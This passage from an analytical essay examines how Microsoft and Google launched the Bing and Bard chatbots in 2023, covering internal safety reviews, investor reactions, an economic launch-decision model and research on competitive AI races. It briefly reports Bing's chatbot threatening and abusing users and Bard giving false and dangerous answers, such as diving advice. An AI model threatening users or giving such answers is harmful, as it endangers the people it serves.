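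The number of conversations is better evidence that people liked the product. Users had held 45 million chats by early March and more than 500 million by 4 May. If Microsoft counted them the same way both times, that is about 1.5 million a day in the first month and 8 million a day over the next eight weeks. Wider access and looser limits explain part of the increase, but the threats evidently hadn't scared many people away. Some may have joined the waitlist because they wanted to talk to Sydney.

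On Microsoft's *Fiscal Year 2023 Third Quarter Earnings Conference Call* (2023), held on 25 April, Satya Nadella told investors that daily installs of Bing's mobile app had quadrupled since launch, that Bing had gained share in the United States and that he was "very encouraged" by how people were using it. He repeated the March figure of more than 100 million daily users. Neither he nor Amy Hood mentioned Sydney in their prepared remarks.

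Search and news advertising revenue, after payments to the partners that send Bing traffic, had grown 10% over the year. Two percentage points of that growth came from buying the advertising company Xandr. Hood expected about 10% growth again the next quarter. This was healthy growth, but not a surge in revenue from a new kind of search.

The risk to Microsoft's reputation with business customers had always been more serious than the risk to Bing. Those customers don't seem to have been put off either. More than 2,500 organizations, including Mercedes-Benz and Shell, were using the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, ten times as many as a quarter earlier. Nadella didn't say how many others had hesitated because of Sydney, but a tenfold increase in the quarter of the scandal makes serious damage to the company unlikely.

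Microsoft's engineers had to spend weeks repairing the chatbot, and for a while users could ask it only five questions in a row. The launch also affected people outside the company. Roose had trouble sleeping, O'Brien was shaken by the abuse, and anyone who relied on Bing's version of a financial report could have lost money without Microsoft ever finding out.

### Could Microsoft have known it would get off lightly?

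Before Bing's worst conversations became public, some people expected Microsoft to suffer little harm from the chatbot's mistakes. On 8 February, the AP wrote that the company had less to lose than Google in experimenting with search. Microsoft's executives also knew this, and they had seen ChatGPT grow more popular for two months even though it invented facts. They had called the new Bing a preview, which gave them an excuse for its mistakes.

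Microsoft had less reason to be confident about abuse. ChatGPT's users had forgiven its errors, but that didn't show they would forgive threats, and Tay had embarrassed Microsoft so badly that the company withdrew it. In January, it would have been reasonable to expect Microsoft to have to take down a chatbot that threatened people, at least for a while. The turn limit made that unnecessary, but Microsoft seems to have thought of the limit only after the trouble started.

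Microsoft was also fortunate that Roose, O'Brien, Lazar and von Hagen, whom Bing abused, all understood that they were talking to a language model. Von Hagen told TIME that he did not feel personally at risk. A lonely or suicidal person might have taken the same messages seriously. Neither Bing's small market share nor its waitlist would have protected Microsoft from the consequences, because Microsoft had admitted a million people from that waitlist while knowing little about any of them.

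## Google announces and releases Bard

Two months before Microsoft launched the new Bing, Google decided to hurry. According to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), Sundar Pichai decided within nine days of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to prepare a range of AI products immediately. The first important one was Bard, which Google announced on 6 February 2023 and opened to the public on 21 March, although two of its risk reviewers had advised against it.

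### The code red

Google's management declared a "code red", which Grant and Metz (2022), in *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business*, compared to pulling a fire alarm. One Google executive described the effort as make or break for the company's future. Grant and Metz also wrote that Google might still be reluctant to replace its search engine with a chatbot, because digital ads brought in more than 80% of its revenue and a chatbot is poorly suited to showing them.

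Pichai needed the cooperation of the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives that discussed the safety of Google's products. He asked Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, to persuade them. Walker was a good choice because a company's chief lawyer is usually the person who tells it to slow down. His staff had been preparing slides for a council meeting for weeks when, early one Friday afternoon, he told them the agenda had changed and they would need new ones. That Friday was probably 9 December, because the council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out.

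Jen Gennai, who directed the group that checked products against Google's AI principles, Responsible Innovation, attended the meeting. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's copy of the April 2023 *New York Times* article that also revealed the warnings from Microsoft's ethicists, describes a recording of Gennai talking to her staff. She told them that Walker's message to the executives had been "This is the company priority", followed by "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some of the executives answered that they would maintain safety standards. Walker asked for concerns only after Pichai had decided to go ahead, so the executives could more easily influence how Google released its AI than whether it did.

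Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also came back. They had left their daily roles in 2019 but still controlled a majority of the shareholders' votes. In December 2022 they held several meetings with executives at Pichai's invitation, approved plans to add more chatbot features to search, and suggested ideas of their own, according to a January 2023 *New York Times* report republished by Khaleej Times. The reporters had seen an internal slide presentation with plans for more than 20 new products in 2023 and a demonstration of a search engine with chatbot features.

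Google needed faster reviews to release that many products in a year, so it came up with the "Green Lane", a process that pushed the employees who check whether technology is fair and ethical to approve AI projects more quickly. The *Times* report describes the Green Lane as established, but *The Philadelphia Inquirer*'s summary of that report describes it as only a proposal, so it may not have been operating by January. Google also planned to let teams developing AI conduct some reviews themselves. In a document it had not prepared for the public, it said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing the technology.

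The slides listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks. All three can harm other people, but a company can also expect to be sued over them. Google set a higher standard for the search chatbot, where its priorities included getting facts right and preventing misinformation. For other products, it would only try to curb such problems. Google had also compared its tools for detecting hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content with the results OpenAI reported for its own. OpenAI's tools did better in every category, even though Google had spent years keeping its chatbots from the public.

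Google scored its products in several categories to decide whether they were ready for release, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report based on internal documents and 18 current and former employees. That December, Gennai told her staff that a product might not need 99% for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, and that "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough. Child safety still required 100%. The lower fairness score was a large concession to make in a month, but Bloomberg didn't explain what a point measured, so it's unclear how many more biased answers it would allow.

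Timnit Gebru thought Google had been cautious earlier because it lacked a strong enough business reason to take risks. She thought ChatGPT might have given it one, and that Google might now decide to take the risk. "Now they might think it's a threat to their core business", she told the *Washington Post* in January.

### What Pichai promised investors

Pichai had to explain a disappointing quarter on the 2 February earnings call. Revenue from "Search & other" had fallen 2% from a year earlier, to $42.6 billion, mostly because of exchange rates. Operating income had fallen 17%, and Google had just announced about 12,000 job cuts.

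Sundar Pichai told investors that Google would make LaMDA available in the coming weeks and months, and that people would soon be able to use its newest language models "as a companion to Search". He also said Google had been preparing for this moment since early 2022. This is partly true, since Google announced AI Test Kitchen in May 2022, but it leaves out the orders he had given that December.

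When Doug Anmuth asked about quality and trust, Pichai said the company would be careful. It would launch some products through Labs, its label for opt-in experiments, and others as unfinished beta features, then scale up slowly. He said Google needed to be "iterating in public" because the models would keep getting better.

These promises partly conflict, because a careful company tries to find a product's faults before anyone uses it, whereas a company that iterates in public relies on users to find some of them. Pichai could keep both promises with a staged release, provided the first users were few and knew they were testing the product. Investors could hold him to a launch in the coming months, but he did not say how accurate a chatbot had to be before Google would release it, or what he meant by "slowly".

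Pichai had told the analyst who asked about trust that Google would be careful. When Eric Sheridan then asked about disruption, Pichai ended his answer by promising that Google would "be bold, put things out, get feedback, and iterate".

The first question on the call, from Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley, had been whether the extra computing would reduce Google's profit margins. Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, said that AI needed more computing but also made new products possible. She expected capital spending in 2023 to be about the same as in 2022, with more of it going to computers and less to offices. In his answer to Anmuth, Pichai also said that serving costs would have to improve. He may have had cost in mind as well as safety when he promised to scale up slowly.

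### The telescope error

Four days after the call, Pichai (2023) announced Bard as an "experimental conversational AI service" in *An important next step on our AI journey*. "Trusted testers" would get it first, and the public would get it a few weeks later. He promised that Google would combine their feedback with its own testing to ensure Bard's answers met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness". A year earlier, the full version of LaMDA had scored 73% on groundedness, and Bard ran on a much smaller version of that model.

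The announcement came with a short animation in which a user asks Bard what new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a 9-year-old about. One of Bard's suggestions was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. But the Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first one in 2004, 17 years before Webb's launch. Webb took its own first picture of such a planet in 2022, and Bard probably misstated this as the first by any telescope.

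Google also used the animation as an advertisement on Twitter, where it had been viewed more than a million times by the time Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February. Google had picked the question and had as long as it liked to check the reply, so the error is better evidence of a hurried announcement than of how often Bard was wrong. A spokesperson said the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, "something that we're kicking off this week" with the trusted testers. Google had been testing LaMDA internally for at least two years, but it advertised Bard before outsiders had tested it.

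### What investors punished

Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8% on 8 February, according to Bove (2023) in *A robot's $100 billion error*. At one point they were down 9%, and investors traded almost three times as many shares as usual. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value, more than Google earned from "Search & other" in seven months.

Bard's mistake about a telescope could not have directly cost Google anything like $100 billion, because it would not stop people from clicking on ads. A company's market value depends on the profits investors expect over many years, so the error could only matter this much if investors saw it as a sign of a bigger problem. They might have concluded, for example, that Bard was worse than ChatGPT or that Google was panicking.

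The same day, Google gave a presentation in Paris that also disappointed investors. Coulter and Bensinger noted in their Reuters report, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, that Google gave no details of how or when it would build Bard into its main search engine. Microsoft had opened the new Bing to its first users the day before. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said Google seemed to have "fallen asleep" on putting AI into search, had then scrambled to catch up, and had made an embarrassing error because it was rushing.

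Another possibility is that investors were reacting to Microsoft. King Lip, whose firm owned shares in both companies, said people were starting to ask whether Microsoft would be a formidable competitor in Google's main business. But he thought the worries might be overblown, since Bing was still far behind. Microsoft's launch also can't explain the fall on its own, because Alphabet's shares were still well up on the year when trading closed on launch day, and the new information on Wednesday was about Google.

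Reuters found the error just before the presentation began, so a daily share price can't separate the effect of the error from that of the presentation. Bing had made more mistakes in its launch demonstration, but Microsoft's shares did not fall as much. The comparison is imperfect because hardly anyone noticed Bing's mistakes for several days, but it offers limited evidence that investors didn't object to false answers as such.

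The most likely explanation combines all three causes. Microsoft's launch made investors want proof that Google could respond, and the error and the presentation both suggested that it wasn't ready. If so, Google's executives could conclude from the fall either that they should test Bard for longer or that they had already waited too long.

The fears also turned out to be exaggerated. Google renamed Bard Gemini in 2024, and by May 2026 it had 900 million regular users, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). But Pichai couldn't have known this in February 2023, when he had to decide how soon to release a chatbot that had just embarrassed him.

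### Objections from employees

Some Google employees wanted Pichai to wait. In February, one posted a note to an internal message group that began "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many agreed that Bard's answers contradicted each other or got simple facts badly wrong.

At a staff meeting on 2 March, an employee asked why search should be the first big application for a technology that was bad at sticking to facts. Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, replied, "I just want to be very clear: Bard is not search." He called it a creative companion but admitted that Google couldn't stop people from using it like search (Mollman, 2023, *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*, citing CNBC). Another employee called the launch a "knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Pichai disagreed and said, correctly, that Google had been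 working on AI for a long time, though the employee was asking about the previous three months.

Six days later, Porat spoke at a Morgan Stanley conference. In the transcript published by Alphabet (2023), she said Google didn't launch products just because a new technology was available. "We have billions of people around the globe who trust us," she said, and they relied on Google for accurate and timely information. This is the clearest public statement of why an incumbent might need to be more careful than its competitors. But Porat was explaining to investors why Google had not yet released Bard, and her argument would have applied just as well two weeks later, when it did.

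Shortly before the release, Google asked employees to try Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that a pilot who followed its landing instructions would often crash, and a third found that its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". The diving advice was the more realistic danger, since someone planning a dive might well ask a chatbot how quickly to come up. These employees were worried about harm to people outside the company, whereas the note from February could equally have been written out of embarrassment about a poor product.

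In March, two members of Gennai's team submitted their risk evaluation of Bard, in which they recommended blocking its release. They believed Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements and was not ready despite its safeguards. According to two people familiar with the process, Gennai removed the recommendation and made Bard's risks look less severe.

Gennai disputed this. She told the *Times* that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed. She told Bloomberg that the decision had not been hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who had approved a limited experimental launch with more training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

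The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Gennai could have lengthened the list of risks while describing some of them as less serious. She explained that reviewers had no say in whether to launch, which sounds more like a reason for removing the recommendation than a denial that she removed it. Only the two versions of the document could show whether the leaders got a milder warning than the reviewers intended, and neither newspaper published them.

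Her description of the reviewers' role is harder to accept. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page summary, ends with the step "Reviewers decide whether to pursue or not pursue the AI application under review". The page is undated and describes each review as unique, so the rule may not have applied to Bard, and "reviewers" could include executives more senior than Gennai's team. But if it did, Google's decision to call Bard an experiment took away the reviewers' power to stop it.

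Employees told Bloomberg that after the code red, Google's leaders also decided that the public might forgive a product's faults as long as the company called it an experiment. The label could therefore reduce both the embarrassment from a bad answer and the number of people inside Google who could object to the release. A bad answer about scuba diving was still just as dangerous for users who didn't take the warning seriously.

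Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots, which is plausible given Bing's behavior in February. Google's spokesman said responsible AI remained a top priority. But other employees said the company had told its ethics staff not to get in the way of the new products or try to kill them. Two employees said ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most products, so Bard may have received more scrutiny than Google's rules required.

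What Google knew is also much clearer than what Microsoft knew. Nobody has shown that the complaint from India about Sydney reached anyone who could have delayed the new Bing. Google's senior leaders had Gennai's written analysis of the risks when they approved Bard, and thousands of employees had read a colleague's plea not to launch it.

### The caution that remained

Google vice presidents Hsiao and Collins (2023) announced the release on 21 March in *Try Bard and share your feedback*. Adults in the United States and the United Kingdom could join a waitlist, and Google told them in a message that Bard was an experiment that would not always get everything right. The announcement included one of Bard's errors, a wrong scientific name for one of the easy indoor plants a user had asked it to suggest. The executives chose to show this harmless mistake six weeks after an unnoticed one in an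 advertisement had cost Google so much. Users who expect mistakes are less likely to be shocked by them, and perhaps more likely to check the answers.

Google limited the number of exchanges in each Bard conversation from the first day. Microsoft had added such a limit to Bing only after the chatbot began threatening people. Google's caution had left it behind Microsoft, but releasing second meant it could adopt the limit without first going through a similar scandal.

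Bard often offered several drafts of an answer, which suited a creative companion and made the answers look less authoritative than a single reply would have. In January, The Inquirer had quoted a former Google researcher who said the company didn't want the responsibility of giving people single answers. Bard's drafts and its "Google it" button left more of that responsibility with the user.

Pichai said Google used the smaller version of LaMDA because it needed much less computing power and so could serve more people, although the choice looks like another precaution. A smaller model is cheaper to run, but usually less capable and no more truthful. Shortly after the release, Pichai conceded in a podcast interview that "we clearly have more capable models", and Google moved Bard to one of them, according to The Decoder. He also said that getting it right mattered more than getting there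 first. Google could have come closer to that goal by starting with the better model, but that would have been more expensive.

Google's most important precaution was to keep Bard off the main search page. Bard had its own website, and Hsiao and Collins called it a "complementary experience" to search. People who typed a question into Google continued to get links and ads, so a false answer from Bard was less likely to reach someone who thought it came from the search engine. The separation also protected Google's advertising and limited its costs. At the March conference, Nowak had estimated that answering a query with a language model could cost two to three times as much as an ordinary paid search, or more, and Porat replied that Google didn't need to use such models for every query. Concern about either accuracy or money would have given Google good reason to keep Bard separate.

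Google released Bard instead of following the reviewers' recommendation to wait, which suggests that protecting users was not its overriding priority. Catching up does not seem to have been its only concern either, because it kept Bard off the search page, where billions of people would have seen it. Google took more risk with a new product that earned nothing than with search, which earned $162.5 billion a year. This is consistent with the higher standard that the slides had set for chatbots in search.

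On 10 May, Google announced Search Generative Experience, which placed an AI-written answer above the ordinary search results. It was a Labs experiment of the kind Pichai had promised in February. People had to sign up for it, and the first of them got access on 25 May. Google became less cautious about Bard, however, and dropped its waitlist on 10 May, 50 days after the release. Microsoft had kept its waitlist for Bing chat for 86 days. Most Google Search users saw no such answers in their results until May 2024, when Google began showing them to everyone in the United States under the name AI Overviews.

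## Explanations for the difference, with a worked launch decision

Google held most of the search market both when it refused to release its chatbot and when it hurried to release Bard, so market share alone can't explain its behavior. But by December 2022, Google stood to lose more by waiting. A simple rule for launch decisions that separates the losses from waiting from the other stakes helps explain why Microsoft and Google made different choices about similar chatbots.

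### A launch rule

Suppose a company has a working chatbot and must decide whether to launch it now or wait. Let G be the revenue it gains by launching and W the revenue it loses if it waits while rivals launch. Let q be the chance of a visible failure, such as a widely reported threat to a user, and L the cost of that failure to the company. On average, launching is worth G − qL and waiting is worth −W, so the company should launch now if

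G + W > qL

G is a net figure. If a chatbot earns $3 billion but costs the company's own search engine $2 billion in ad revenue, G is $1 billion.

Suppose, for illustration, that whichever company launches first takes two percentage points of the search advertising market from the other. At Microsoft's estimate of $2 billion a point, that is worth $4 billion a year. Suppose also that a visible failure costs a company 5% of one year's search revenue. That annual revenue was about $12 billion for Microsoft and $162 billion for Google.

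Both revenue figures are a little high because they include some ads outside search. Amy Hood spoke of an $18 billion advertising business on Microsoft's launch-day call, but that total includes LinkedIn. Microsoft estimated that the search advertising market was worth about $200 billion. That would give Google 81% of the market and Microsoft 6%, fairly close to their shares of US searches. The 5% cost of a failure is a guess.

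With these numbers, in billions of dollars, the rule gives three results:

- Microsoft: 4 > 0.6q, which is true for every possible q
- Google with no rival about to launch (G = 0, W = 0): 0 > 8.1q, which is false for every q above zero
- Google when waiting costs it two points (G = 0, W = 4): 4 > 8.1q, which is true if q is below about 0.49

Microsoft launches even if it is certain to embarrass itself. Google refuses even a tiny risk when it has nothing to gain and no rival to fear, but it accepts almost a 49% chance of failure once a rival can take two points from it. Its chatbot and its concern for users are the same in both cases.

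### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time. Google's column assumes that waiting costs it share.

| Change to the example | Microsoft launches if | Google launches if |
|---|---|---|
| None | q is anything | q < 0.49 |
| One share point is at stake, not two | q is anything | q < 0.25 |
| A failure costs 1% of search revenue | q is anything | q is anything |
| A failure costs 10% of search revenue | q is anything | q < 0.25 |
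| A failure costs 50% of search revenue | q < 0.67 | q < 0.05 |
| A failure costs 5% of the whole company's revenue | q < 0.40 | q < 0.28 |
| A failure costs either company $5 billion | q < 0.80 | q < 0.80 |
| The change in share lasts three years | q is anything | q is anything |
| The chatbot also replaces 1% of the company's own search revenue | q is anything | q < 0.29 |

Microsoft's result is robust if a failure damages only its search business, because the failure would have to destroy more than a third of a year's search revenue before the risk could change the decision. But Microsoft's total revenue was about $200 billion, so a failure that reduced it by 5% would cost $10 billion. Microsoft should then launch only if the chance of failure is below 40%, a threshold not much higher than Google's. Its confidence made sense only if a scandal at Bing would not drive away Office and cloud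 computing customers.

Google's threshold of 0.49 is much less stable, and modest changes in the assumptions move it anywhere from 0.05 to no limit. Much depends on how long a loss of market share would last. People rarely change their default search engine, so users who left Google might stay away for years, while a scandal could fade within months. If the loss of share lasts just over two years and a failure costs the same as before, Google should launch even if failure is certain.

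If a failure would cost either company the same $5 billion, both have the same threshold. The incumbent's extra caution after a rival launches therefore comes entirely from the assumption that damage grows with the size of the business. This is plausible for lost trust, since losing 5% of its users would cost Google far more than losing 5% would cost Microsoft. It is less plausible for the cost of repairing a chatbot.

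When G and W are both zero, Google declines to launch under every change in the table, but only because the example was set up to produce that result. If a chatbot would have brought Google even $800 million of new revenue, the company should have launched once the chance of failure fell below 10%.

When Google released Bard, a visible mistake was almost certain. Employees had complained about its errors, and one had already appeared in an advertisement. If Google put the chance of a costly failure at 90%, then under the original numbers, launching made sense only if waiting would cost at least $7.3 billion, or almost four share points. But Google had also reduced the cost of a failure by calling Bard an experiment and keeping it off the search page. If that cost fell to 2% of search revenue, or about $3.2 billion, then the prospect of losing two share points by waiting was enough to justify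 the launch.

### Why an incumbent gains less

The economist Kenneth Arrow explained why G tends to be small for an incumbent. Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, considered an invention that makes a product cheaper to produce. He compared a monopolist, which would use the invention itself, with an outside inventor who could license it to a competitive industry. If the monopolist's profit is P before the invention and P′ afterward, it gains only

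P′ − P

If the invention cuts costs enough, the outside inventor can collect all of P′ in royalties. Arrow proved that the inventor still gains more than the monopolist if the saving is smaller, although the royalties are then less than P′. This difference in gains is called the replacement effect. For example, if an old product earns $100 million a year and its replacement would earn $120 million, the monopolist gains $20 million a year by inventing the replacement, while an outsider could gain $120 million.

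A successful search chatbot could have put Google in the position of Arrow's monopolist, because much of the chatbot's revenue would only have replaced revenue from ordinary search ads. But Arrow assumed that no outsider could invent anything for the monopolist's market. He wrote that a temporary monopoly open to newcomers was closer to competition, and that describes Google's position much better after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

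A chatbot also doesn't make ordinary search obsolete the way a cheaper production method makes an expensive one obsolete. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, points out that a monopolist can sometimes earn more by selling an old and a new product together than a newcomer could earn from the new one alone. Google could offer Bard next to search and keep showing ads to everyone who preferred links.

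Arrow was writing about the incentive to invent. Google had plenty of that, since it had built two chatbots before ChatGPT came out. The replacement effect better explains why Google didn't release them.

### Why an incumbent might move first

Twenty years after Arrow, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that a monopolist can have more reason than a newcomer to develop a new technology first. In their 1982 model, which Gilbert summarizes in his survey, the two companies compete for a patent, and the one that spends more on research wins it. Suppose the monopolist earns $100 million a year. If the newcomer wins the patent, competition lowers prices, leaving the monopolist with $40 million and the newcomer with $30 million. The newcomer will spend up to $30 million to enter the market, but the monopolist will spend up to $60 million to keep it out.

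The monopolist's $60 million corresponds to W in the launch rule. Arrow's monopolist compares its profits with the new product to the profits it already has, whereas Gilbert and Newbery's compares them to the profits it would have left after a rival arrived. Google's incentives were closer to Arrow's model while no chatbot seemed about to threaten search, and closer to Gilbert and Newbery's after ChatGPT was released.

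However, Google couldn't have kept its rivals out by launching LaMDA in 2021. Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on the winner getting a patent that blocks every other way into the market, and no patent stopped OpenAI from building its own chatbot. An early launch might even have encouraged OpenAI to hurry, as the rumor about Claude reportedly did.

The result has other weaknesses. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that it fails if companies can sell their patent rights, because newcomers who are better at research will then always win the race. In Jennifer Reinganum's 1983 model, also in Gilbert's survey, spending more on research raises a company's chances of success but doesn't guarantee it. If the invention makes the old product obsolete, the monopolist again invests less than its challenger. The monopolist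 can regain the stronger incentive if the old product remains a close substitute, as links probably were for chatbot answers in 2023.

Waiting can also benefit a company. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when companies release AI that may be unsafe, and finds that competition can lead them to launch too early or too late. They may launch too early to gain the advantage of being first, especially when their technologies are similar, or wait too long because they can learn from a rival's experiment without running it themselves. Google learned from Bing's trouble with long conversations in this way. This information offsets some of the loss from waiting and, if it is valuable enough, can make W negative.

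### Why a trailing company takes more risk

Under the launch rule, a gain of $1 billion offsets a loss of $1 billion. A company that is far behind may weigh the two differently, because it has little left to lose. Microsoft had 6% of search advertising revenue to lose and 94% to gain, while Google had 81% to lose and 19% to gain.

In Cabral (2000), *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, two companies with fixed research budgets each choose between two lines of research. If they choose the same one, they succeed or fail together and the gap between them stays the same, but if they choose differently, one can succeed while the other fails. A leader that is well ahead has more to lose from being caught than to gain from extending its lead, so it wants to copy its rival. The trailing company wants to do something different, and will sometimes choose a less promising line just because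 the leader is less likely to choose it.

Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, find a similar result when companies directly choose how much risk to take. The companies in their model can make the outcome more or less variable without changing its average. Patient companies play it safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind.

Both models fit February 2023 fairly well. Microsoft had spent years improving ordinary search, but so had Google. A chatbot was a different approach that could change their positions, and Google responded by copying it. But Cabral warns that the strategy is much less clear with more than two competitors, and OpenAI was already a third. In his model, the trailing company also falls further behind on average, so taking the risk can be rational even if it usually fails.

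*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants were paired up and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved them forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

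Unsafe choices were about equally common with maximum risks of 60% and 90%, although the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher. They had also predicted that people more inclined to take risks would make more unsafe choices, but the data didn't support that either.

The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players copied their opponents. When one player chose unsafe, the odds that the other would do so in the next round rose by 80% to 90%. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

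Participants playing for small sums are a poor substitute for executives, but their copying resembles how Altman reportedly responded to the rumor about Anthropic and how Pichai responded to ChatGPT.

### Races in which everyone shares the danger

Some economists and philosophers have studied competition to build AI so powerful that a failure would be a disaster for everyone. Their models help explain how competition reduces caution, although they aren't about embarrassing chatbots.

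In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), *Racing to the Precipice*, each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of

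μ ÷ (e × n)

or 1 if the result is higher. Here n is the number of teams, μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks, and e measures how much each team minds another team winning. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, giving a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%. If two teams mind each other's success half as much, they take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

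Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. If all the teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so the leader is less careful when its lead is narrow. With two teams and μ and e both 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Google may have felt its lead was comfortable in 2021, when few people outside the company could use anything like LaMDA, and ChatGPT would have changed that. But in the model the first team to finish wins everything, while a company could release a search chatbot second without losing the whole market.

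*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that racers can end up behaving as if a shared catastrophe were impossible, however bad it would be. The launch rule can reproduce this result. Suppose a failure costs the company L whether its own product or a rival's causes it, and let r be the chance that the rival's product fails if the company waits. The company should then launch if

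G + W > (q − r)L

If the two products are equally dangerous, the right side is zero and the company ignores the danger. This resembles Amodei's reasoning about Claude after OpenAI had started the race. It doesn't describe Bing's threats, which embarrassed Microsoft far more than Google.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. In its model, the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading company's AI has moved ahead of what safety research can handle. If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, the leader eventually pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, while the follower keeps racing. Google's long wait looks a little like such a pause, although its executives were worried about reputation and false answers, not a catastrophe. In the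 model, restraint is also harder when companies can hide their progress, which could help explain why a mere rumor about Claude had such an effect.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, but would take 69 months if a common rule set their pace. They go faster because each wants to win and because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The desire to win accounts for 65% of the extra risk at the higher of two assumed levels of danger, and 44% at the lower. These percentages are averages, because the result depends on which motive Gan removes first. Gan also chose the strength of competition to match an assumed speed, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

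*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting an industry's resources among more companies moves money from safety to speed. In a large enough market, companies keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value. Google might have faced a milder version of this situation in early 2023. It could have preferred a world without search chatbots and still have been right to release one after its rivals had.

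### Harm the company doesn't pay for

The launch rule includes only costs to the company. If a chatbot recommends the wrong painkiller dose and nobody traces the mistake to it, the harm adds nothing to L. A chatbot that declares its love to a newspaper columnist does much less harm but can cost the company far more.

To include third-party harm, let H be the average harm to other people and k the share of it that the company expects to pay for. The company should then launch if

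G + W > qL + kH

Suppose, again only for illustration, that Google faces a 30% chance of a visible failure if it launches, that it would lose two points by waiting, and that Bard would do $6 billion of harm a year. If Google pays for none of the harm, it launches, because waiting would cost it $4 billion and the expected cost of a failure is $2.4 billion. It waits only if it expects to pay for more than about a quarter of the harm.

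Making the company pay for all the harm would still not make its decision right for society. Two share points are worth $4 billion to Google, but if Google loses them, Microsoft gains them, and the public is no richer or poorer. The company's reason to hurry is therefore much stronger than society's. But the rule also leaves out benefits the company can't charge for, such as the time a free chatbot saves its users. The rule can therefore explain why a company launched without showing whether the launch was good for the world.

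A company can also reduce qL without reducing H, as Microsoft did by testing Sydney in India and Google did by calling Bard an experiment.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of mismatch a market failure and gives the example of AI-generated sexual images, where the harm falls on the victims and not the developer. It also warns that companies that delay a release for more testing may lose customers to less careful competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes mandatory insurance against catastrophes, so that insurers would demand minimum precautions from every company. This would raise k for the largest disasters, but it wouldn't cover ordinary mistakes like a wrong dose.

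### Cost to serve

Chatbot answers cost more than ordinary search results, and this affected Google much more than Microsoft. On Microsoft's launch-day call, Phil Ockenden said the new Bing would have a "higher cost-to-serve" but that gross margin dollars (revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service) would grow as more people used it. Hood said each new user would add gross margin even at the higher cost.

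Gross margin can rise in dollars while falling as a percentage of revenue. Suppose a search engine earns $10 and spends $4, leaving a margin of $6, or 60%. If a chatbot attracts new users who bring in $2 and cost $1.50, the margin rises to $6.50 but falls to 54% of revenue. A challenger would welcome that, because most of the people it could attract don't use it yet. An incumbent already has most of the users, so it risks paying more to answer the same people's questions.

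Nadella told the *Financial Times* in February 2023 that the gross margin of search would keep falling from then on. He said any margin in search was extra for Microsoft, while Google had to defend all of its own.

Will Summerlin, an analyst at the investment company ARK Invest, suspected that Microsoft wanted to reduce Google's search profits so that Google could no longer afford to run its cloud business at a loss, Fortune reported that month. Google Cloud, which competed with Microsoft's larger cloud business, had lost $480 million in the previous quarter. Summerlin offered no evidence that Microsoft had planned this, but lower search profits would have hurt Google's cloud business either way.

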